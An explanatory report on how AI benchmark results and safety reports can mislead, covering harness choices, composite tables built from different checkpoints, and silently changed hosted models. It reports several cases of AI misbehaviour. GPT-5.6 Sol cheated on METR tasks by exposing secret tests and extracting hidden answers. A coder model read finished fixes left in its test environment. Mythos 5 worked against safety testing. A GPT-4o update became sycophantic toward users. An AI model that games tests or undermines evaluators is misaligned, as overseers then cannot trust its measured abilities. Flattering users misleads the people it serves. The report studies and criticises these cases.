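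R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows how the harness can affect a comparison between models. It plots two sets of results on a test of command-line programming. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 84.3. In Anthropic's own harness, Mythos 5 scores 88.0, which cuts OpenAI's lead from 4.5 points to 0.8. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would think that even the older GPT-5.5, also at 88.0, was well ahead of Mythos 5.

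It isn't clear which figure for Mythos 5 is fairer. Running every model in the same harness keeps conditions equal, but that harness may suit some models better than others. Letting each developer use its own harness shows every model at its best, but differences in score then partly reflect the harnesses. Changing the harness can shift a score by more than most of the gaps between models on a launch chart. The Decoder cites an Epoch AI analysis in which it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

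*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four companies published with their new models in one week of September 2026. According to Marie, a developer may test its own model with the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting, but copy older or lower-effort scores for its competitors. Meta's table, for example, gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 68.3% on a test of computer use where Anthropic had reported 75.4%. But the differences don't always favour the company that publishes the table. On another test, Meta gave the same model 50.3%, nearly twice the 26.9% that Anthropic had reported.

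Companies can make it a rule to print the best available score for each competitor. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, an anonymous blog post, describes xAI doing this when it launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Competitors had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks in xAI's table.

### Runs in which the model cheated

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat runs in which the model broke the rules, and this decision can affect the result more than anything else in the test. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the software-writing tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it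 hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and published all three results.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
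| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first row assumes that the model would have failed every disputed task without cheating, and the last row assumes that it would have solved them all, so these rows correspond to the two limits in the SWE-bench calculation. Those limits were 4.6 points apart, whereas the higher figure here is about 24 times the lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report, points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. If METR had published only one of these figures, readers would have formed a definite and possibly quite wrong idea of the model.

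Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the middle row has such a very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

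When nobody checks for cheating, the disputed runs count as successes. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. An independent developer then discovered that the test environment contained each program's full history, including the finished repairs, which the model had been reading. The high score had received plenty of attention in the days before this discovery.

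### Averages and chosen subgroups

An average can rise while performance gets worse for some users. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement has an example in its results on τ²-bench, which tests how a model handles customer-service requests in three industries. The last row below is a simple average of the other three and does not appear in the announcement.

| Industry | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.6% | 64.8% |
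| Retail | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Telecom | 96.7% | 58.2% |
| Average | 80.1% | 67.7% |

Nearly all of GPT-5's large gain over o3 in the average customer service score comes from telecom. The retail scores are almost equal, and GPT-5's airline score is about two points lower, which may be noise but is not a sign of progress. An airline that saw only the average would expect GPT-5 to be much better at its customer service, but the test found no improvement there.

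OpenAI headlined the telecom score, put all three scores in a table at the end of the page, and did not publish their average. It had a reason to single out telecom, which was the newest part of the benchmark, and it pointed out that no model in the original publication had scored above 49%. But its own table shows that o3 had already reached 58.2%, so the improvement from one OpenAI model to the next was smaller than the text suggests, though still very large. The page includes every score, but anyone who read only the opening paragraphs, or a news story based on them, saw only the best of the three.

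### What outside testers found

Developers often invite outside organisations to test a model before release, and then decide how much of the findings to publish and where. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a 2026 review by the AI safety centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

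The reviewers' main example of a badly presented finding came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but the reviewers objected that it appeared without emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. The card also recorded weaker protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input) and poorer handling of self-harm risks. It is hard to judge how worrying the sevenfold increase is because Simula's summary gives no rates. The increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 5% to 35%.

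The complaint is about emphasis, since Anthropic did publish the finding. The reviewers rated its card above those of its competitors on some other points. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem runs across the industry. They also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. When a developer leaves something out of such a result, other people have little chance of discovering the omission by repeating the test.

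An outside tester can publish its own report, but the developer may have a say in what it publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR discloses this at the top of its report. It says that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it understood the purpose to be protecting confidential information. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can take METR's word that nothing important was cut from this report, but they would have no way of knowing about a report that a developer blocked.

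### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrast this with three voluntary pledges Google had made: to the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming".

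Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a full technical report once the models were generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

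The dispute is partly about when a release happens. Google called the March version a preview and tied its full report to general availability. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Their definition makes more sense for safety information, because a preview that anyone can use carries much the same risks as the finished product. The letter also complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply did not include the testers' findings.

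For about three weeks, people using Gemini 2.5 Pro had benchmark scores but no published safety results. The delay matters even if the eventual model card contained no bad news, because users had to decide without it whether to rely on the model.

OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model" and that o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which presumably grow with capability. It is weaker for everyday risks, because a less capable model can still give dangerous advice or be easier to manipulate. OpenAI had been much more forthcoming about the model's coding results, telling readers exactly how much 23 missing programming problems could lower its score.

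### Good reasons to withhold

Some information should stay out of a public report. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry, recommends withholding three kinds of material. Tests of chemical, biological or cyber risks may include correct answers about how to make a weapon or carry out an attack. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Published test questions could end up in models' training data and contaminate the test. ISED calls this withholding "selective disclosure" and recommends it, so its use of the term is nearly the opposite of this report's.

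ISED's three categories mostly cover the contents of a test and the methods behind it, and seldom justify leaving out the score. An evaluator can report a model's score on 200 questions about dangerous viruses without publishing the questions. ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with some harmless invented examples. Detailed breakdowns are harder to publish safely. A table showing how often each method of attack defeats a model's safeguards would help customers judge the risk, but it would also show attackers which methods to try first. In that case, a developer may be able to safely publish only the overall rate, even though an average can hide a serious weakness.

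The Seoul commitments also allow a company to withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm of disclosure would be out of proportion to the public benefit. This exception could cover details of how a model works, but it is hard to see how it would cover a poor score on a safety test. Such a score is commercially sensitive mainly because customers would care about it, and their interest is also a reason to disclose it.

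In most of these cases the developer can at least state what kind of material is missing and why. If the withheld material could reverse the published conclusion, someone other than the developer also needs to see it. The Seoul commitments provide for companies to share with their home governments what they cannot publish. ISED likewise recommends passing the details of successful attacks securely to the model's developer or to government institutes. The public then has to rely on the reviewer's judgement, so the reviewer must be free to say publicly that the evidence does not support the developer's conclusion. METR did not have that freedom for conclusions that depended on OpenAI's confidential information.

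## How can a report show passes that no single version achieved?

A table of test results can show a pass on every test even though no single version of the model passed them all. This can happen in a composite result, where the entries come from different versions.

### Three versions and three tests

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it scores at least 90 on each of three safety tests. Version 1 fails the second test, so the engineers retrain the model to do better on it. Version 2 passes the second test but now fails the third, so they retrain the model for that test and release the result as version 3.

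| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 96 | 71 | 94 | 2 |
| Version 2 | 97 | 93 | 78 | 2 |
| Version 3 (released) | 85 | 88 | 95 | 1 |
| Published table | 96 | 93 | 95 | 3 |

The team updates an entry in its report only after retraining the model for that test. It therefore publishes scores of 96 from version 1, 93 from version 2 and 95 from version 3. All three scores are genuine, but version 3, the only version customers can use, passes just one test, while each of the two versions the team rejected passed two.

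The team may not know this if it was short of time and ran only the third test on version 3, because nobody would have seen the 85 or the 88. Or it may have run all three tests and left out the failures. Either way, the published table would look the same, and rerunning every test on version 3 would expose the problem.

Training that improves one behaviour can make another worse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that the model was more honest than Opus 4.6 and better at resisting prompt injection, but modestly more prone to giving overly detailed harm-reduction advice on controlled substances. If Anthropic had rerun only the honesty and prompt injection tests and reused Opus 4.6's score for the harm-reduction test, readers would have seen the improvements without the decline.

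### The odds of a clean table

It is far easier to collect passes test by test than to produce one version that passes everything. Suppose a developer has *N* versions and *K* tests, and each version passes each test with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A given version passes every test with probability *p* to the power *K*. The chance that at least one of the *N* versions does so is

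$$1-(1-p^K)^N$$

A composite table needs only one pass per test, from any version, so the developer can fill it with probability

$$\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]^K$$

For three versions and a 60% chance of passing each test, the results are:

| Number of tests | A given version passes all | At least one version passes all | A composite shows all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 52% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 52% |

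With ten tests, the chance that any single version passes them all is less than one in fifty, but the developer has a slightly better than even chance of being able to publish a full table of passes by combining versions. In practice, flaws shared by the versions make it harder to fill the table with passes, while trade-offs between tests make it easier because one version passes where another fails.

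### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, credited it with a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in an announcement reproduced by the developer and blogger Simon Willison. (LMArena's ratings are often called Elo, after the chess rating method.) According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this rating put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

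Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but a reader could easily assume the score described Maverick. The sentence also seems to combine the performance of one version with the cost of another. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting in LMArena's published battles. Hosting companies charge by the amount of text, so this version would probably have cost more per answer than a terser one.

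In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. LMArena also announced that it was changing its policies and adding the released version to the leaderboard. On 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd, while the experimental version had ranked second.

The Decoder cautions that the differences in score between models are often marginal, so a fall of thirty places may be less serious than it sounds. The cause of the fall isn't entirely clear. LMArena's style control adjustment tries to discount the length and formatting of answers. With it on, the experimental version, which people who downloaded Maverick did not get, fell only from second to fifth. Voters may therefore have liked something other than length and formatting, such as its tone, or it may have given better answers.

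Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions, and blamed their uneven quality on hosting companies that had not yet set them up properly. Technical problems of this kind do occur. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, raised the smaller Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on its index after it began accepting correct answers in a format it had previously rejected. But Meta acknowledged that its leaderboard entry was a different version, which poor hosting cannot explain. Meta also denied reports that it had boosted its scores by publishing results from an internal version, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article about a later dispute.

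In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's report on the interview, adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had said he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms with the company's new AI leadership. His statement is better evidence of what people at Meta believed than of exactly what the team did.

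He may have meant only the leaderboard, in which case he was confirming what LMArena had already established. If he also meant the standard benchmarks, Meta's main results table was a composite, which nobody outside the company has shown. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the score of 1417 as a marketing claim to be interpreted separately from the benchmark tables in Meta's model card. This separation is reasonable, especially because researchers had counted 27 private Meta variants on the leaderboard before the launch.

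### The o1 system card

A mismatch of versions can also make a model look worse than it is. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a system card. On many of the card's tests, o1 did no better than the earlier o1-preview. Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, concluded that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways and guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model or cut its thinking time.

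An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a different explanation. OpenAI had run the preparedness evaluations, its tests for catastrophic dangers, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way" and that people should mostly ignore the evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, collected these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

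The posts don't show which checkpoint OpenAI used for the rest of the card. Mowshowitz treated nearly all of OpenAI's own results, including its tests of whether the model refused harmful requests, as coming from the earlier checkpoint, but Roon had mentioned only the preparedness evaluations and an engineering benchmark. Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the final o1 and could not tell which version some of the other outside testers had used. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to o1 and which to o1 pro, a more powerful version, but two days later he had received no substantive answer.

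Someone asked Roon why OpenAI hadn't retested the current version and revised the card. Roon answered that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their capabilities. This was an employee's reply on social media, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, but a company in a hurry could plausibly carry old results over to a new version.

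The second half of Roon's answer is harder to accept, because testing a weaker version is a serious flaw if the test is meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous. Mowshowitz mainly complained that OpenAI had published a card for o1, meant to show that o1 was safe to release, with results from a substantially weaker model. He called the cybersecurity results "completely obsolete".

Mowshowitz contrasted them with METR's evaluation, in which o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR thought about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. Mowshowitz suspected OpenAI had underestimated o1 in rating it low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. He didn't think o1 would turn out to be high risk, but he feared the same mistakes could lead a company to misjudge a later model that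 was.

### When a weaker version looks safer

A weaker checkpoint's score shows that the released model can do *at least* so much, which is enough for a buyer. A regulator worried about weapons needs to know that it can do *at most* so much. If *C* is the tested checkpoint's score and *T* is the score at which a capability becomes dangerous, then the developer needs to establish that

$$C + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{elicitation}} < T$$

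The first added term is the most that later training could have contributed. The second is the most that better elicitation could contribute, meaning better prompts, tools or other ways of drawing out what the model can do.

Suppose the danger threshold is 50 and an earlier checkpoint scores 38. If later training could have added 8 points and better elicitation could add 10, the released model might reach 56, so the test has not ruled out the danger. If the developer then tests the released model and it scores 39, the developer only has to add the 10 points for elicitation, which gives 49, just under the threshold.

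OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 card that its preparedness results were "a lower bound for potential risks". Mowshowitz correctly replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. OpenAI's warning about elicitation was fair, but testing an earlier checkpoint added a second source of underestimation that readers of the card could easily miss.

Results from tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, are harder to apply to later versions. Further training can make a model refuse more or less often, so an earlier checkpoint's score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on a later version's score.

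A developer that has tested several snapshots for dangerous capabilities can report the highest score for each capability. The result is still a composite, because the highest biology and hacking scores may come from different snapshots. But if the released version was among those tested, none of the reported scores will be lower than that version's own. The developer needs to label the scores as maxima, or readers will think that one model achieved them all.

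Where a high score means safe behaviour, the cautious choice is the lowest score on each test across versions. For the invented model at the start, those scores are 85, 71 and 78, so it would fail all three tests. The highest scores are 97, 93 and 95, which would make it look even better than the misleading table did.

### One name for two o3 models

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released a model under that name the following April. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, had tested the first version on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The April version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing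 o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and said that users would not get the computing power available to the preview. It had also tuned the released model for chat and other products, and added the ability to work with images. OpenAI said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the settings.

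It isn't certain that the released o3 would have scored lower at its highest setting. When ARC Prize tried that setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on the full set could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard and warned that earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, so the 82% probably overstates the model's accuracy on the full set.

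ARC Prize handled the version change well. It added a notice to its December post stating that the released o3 was not the version it had tested, and began calling the tested version o3-preview.

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had claimed in December that o3 could solve 25% of them. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the results Epoch AI published on 18 April were lower. Epoch AI put the score at about 10%, and Dataconomy (2025) says that differences in the test setup or the version of o3 may explain the gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do much more work on each question. OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

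OpenAI had therefore given attentive readers both a high and a low estimate. The 25% was still a poor guide to the product, because customers could not choose the settings that produced it. Anyone who paired the December scores with the April prices would have described a model that customers could not buy.

### GPT-6 Astra's launch table

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a long table of scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and models from Anthropic and Google. Some scores changed within hours. Forlini traced the changes through copies in an internet archive. The last column below gives the figures from OpenAI's page, *GPT-6 Astra*, as of 5 September.

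| Model and test | First version | Revised | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
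| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Readers therefore can't assume that all the figures for Astra came from the same checkpoint, though this doesn't prove that the table mixed checkpoints. Different research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, so a table can easily combine results from different checkpoints without anyone intending it.

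Some revisions made Astra look better, but others improved Anthropic's or Sol's scores, which narrowed Astra's lead. Several scores later returned to their original values. This looks more like a hurried attempt to combine results from several teams than a plan to improve Astra's image, though the archived pages can't show what anyone intended.

Random noise explains some of the changes better than others. The hallucination rates for Astra and Sol fell and rose together, which suggests a change in the test, the grading or the settings that affected both models. A new checkpoint of Astra would not have changed Sol's score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the scores in the table differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, so one problem is probably worth that much. If so, Sol's drop amounts to one problem and Fable 5.1's to four.

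Readers can't do this kind of calculation for the hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the test and omitted the number of items. Luck would produce a change as large as Astra's about one time in twenty if each run used 500 different items, but almost never if each used 2,000.

The revised score for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, was 11.5%. OpenAI said that this score came from a reasoning level it did not sell, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%. Both scores were correctly labeled "GPT-5.6 Sol", but only the 5.5% came from a setting that customers could use.

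Even without any revisions, the table would combine scores from different settings. According to a note under it, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort means how long the model reasons. Customers choose one effort level for a task, and one level might not produce all the scores in the table.

This happened on a small scale with ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest benchmark. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists put Astra's score at 98.6%, and the published page put it at 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, the first at Astra's "max" effort level and the second at "high". OpenAI's page also quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on 96% of the levels, which comes from the "max" run. The page therefore combines results from two runs, although the scores are so close that this hardly matters.

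The safeguards are a more important difference. Astra scored 100% on the main ExploitBench test with its production safeguards off, while the public version refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks. OpenAI states both facts in its announcement. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure danger, but a company that bought Astra to test its own defences would not get the version that scored 100%.

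Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are common because checkpoints and settings are still changing in the days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the assessment. Anthropic does part of this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which begins with a dated list of corrections, so readers can learn of a revision without searching an internet archive. One entry changes a score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

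### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize tested Astra on it with two harnesses and published both sets of scores. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so it can keep using earlier work.

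| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort level did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

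OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had pointed to the same problem in July. It explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that these settings matched the way people use its models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

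François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if the companies clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now states that a result may come from either harness.

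With both harnesses disclosed, neither of Astra's scores is misleading on its own. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, and the 99.9% is probably closer to what it can do in OpenAI's products. But comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness with two settings changed, but it included no matching note for Sol.

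The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison in its launch coverage. Two days later, it published what amounted to a correction. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the two figures came from different tests and that the outlet's earlier story had left this out. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, but the mixed comparison makes the ratio look like thirteen. Astra is far ahead either way, and OpenAI could have shown that by printing 62.7% beside the 7.8% and giving the 99.9% separately.

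## How does a system change after it has been tested?

Providers change their hosted services often, sometimes to improve them and sometimes by accident.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted coding assistant to fix a bug. The request includes a model name, which may be an alias. A router chooses which servers, or even which model, will handle it. The service adds its system prompt before the programmer's request, and a safety filter may block the request. A reasoning budget limits how long the model can reason before it answers. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, doing its arithmetic at some numerical precision. The model may also use tools, such as a program that runs code, and a second filter may check the answer before the programmer sees it.

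The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

| Part of the service | Example of a change | Earlier results it could make obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name points to a new snapshot | All of them |
| Router | Easy questions go to a smaller model | Average quality, and safety results from a single route |
| System prompt | A new instruction to be brief | Tests of tone, refusals and thoroughness |
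| Safety filter | A stricter rule on chemistry | Rates of blocked requests, both harmful and harmless |
| Weights | Another round of training | All of them |
| Numerical precision | Compression to save memory | Narrow leads over competitors, and scores on long tasks |
| Tools | Access to a search engine | Limits on what the model can do, including dangerous things |
| Reasoning budget | A lower default | Scores in mathematics and programming |

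Some results remain valid after a system changes. If a provider loosens a safety filter, a test of dangerous capabilities done with the filter off still holds, but the published rate of blocked attacks is no longer accurate. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of change has happened. None of the providers Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosed in its responses which route had handled a request.

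### Ten models called deepseek-chat

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has left an unusually clear record of the releases behind one alias, deepseek-chat. Abraham and Bucknall count ten in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives their dates and, for half of them, scores from before and after the release.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | One of DeepSeek's before-and-after scores |
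|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions: 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH): 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Win rate on ArenaHard: 68.3% to 76.3% |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | – |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Mathematics (AIME): 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | – |
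| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | – |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | – |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | – |

These scores all went up, so an old score would probably understate what a later deepseek-chat could do. However, DeepSeek chose which scores to publish, and they are little evidence of whether the model became safer. Releases could also be so close together that an evaluator who started a week of tests on 25 September 2025 would have begun with one model and finished with another, and the evaluation would have mixed results from both.

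DeepSeek went on to change the models behind newer names. On 31 July 2026 it gave programmers who used deepseek-v4-flash a retrained model but kept the old version on its website and app. On 10 September it retired the model behind deepseek-v4-flash and temporarily sent requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. DeepSeek published the version and date of each change, but programs that used the names kept working, so their owners had no particular reason to read the change log.

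### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company had tested the new version before releasing it, but the update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version did well overall on the standard tests, which cover mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company released the new version on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

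The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also tested the combined model, rather than relying on results from the old version, but it didn't include a test for sycophancy.

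*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from 2026, describes this as a general weakness. According to the paper, evaluators often use prompts that are handcrafted or chosen because they are likely to cause failures, and these may not bring out a new kind of misbehaviour. It proposes simulating the model's deployment as realistically as possible before release.

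OpenAI watched the early signs over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users therefore encountered at least three systems called GPT-4o in less than a week: the old model, the new one, and the new one with a different prompt. The company had expected the model update to be subtle and hadn't announced it proactively. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay a launch.

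### Three faults at Anthropic

A service can also change when nobody intends it to. In August and September 2025, three faults made several Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the infrastructure that runs the models.

The first was a routing error that began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread its traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

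An ordinary benchmark would have been unlikely to catch this error in its first weeks. Suppose a model normally gets 70% on a 500-question test, with a standard error of about two points. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by less than one point, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. But some users could be affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

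The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one of the likelier tokens. Parts of Anthropic's software worked at different precisions and could rank the tokens differently, so the likeliest one was sometimes left out of the selection. Anthropic had been working around this since December 2024. In late August it corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a worse bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens. The bug appeared only with some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), so the same prompt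 could succeed once and fail the next time.

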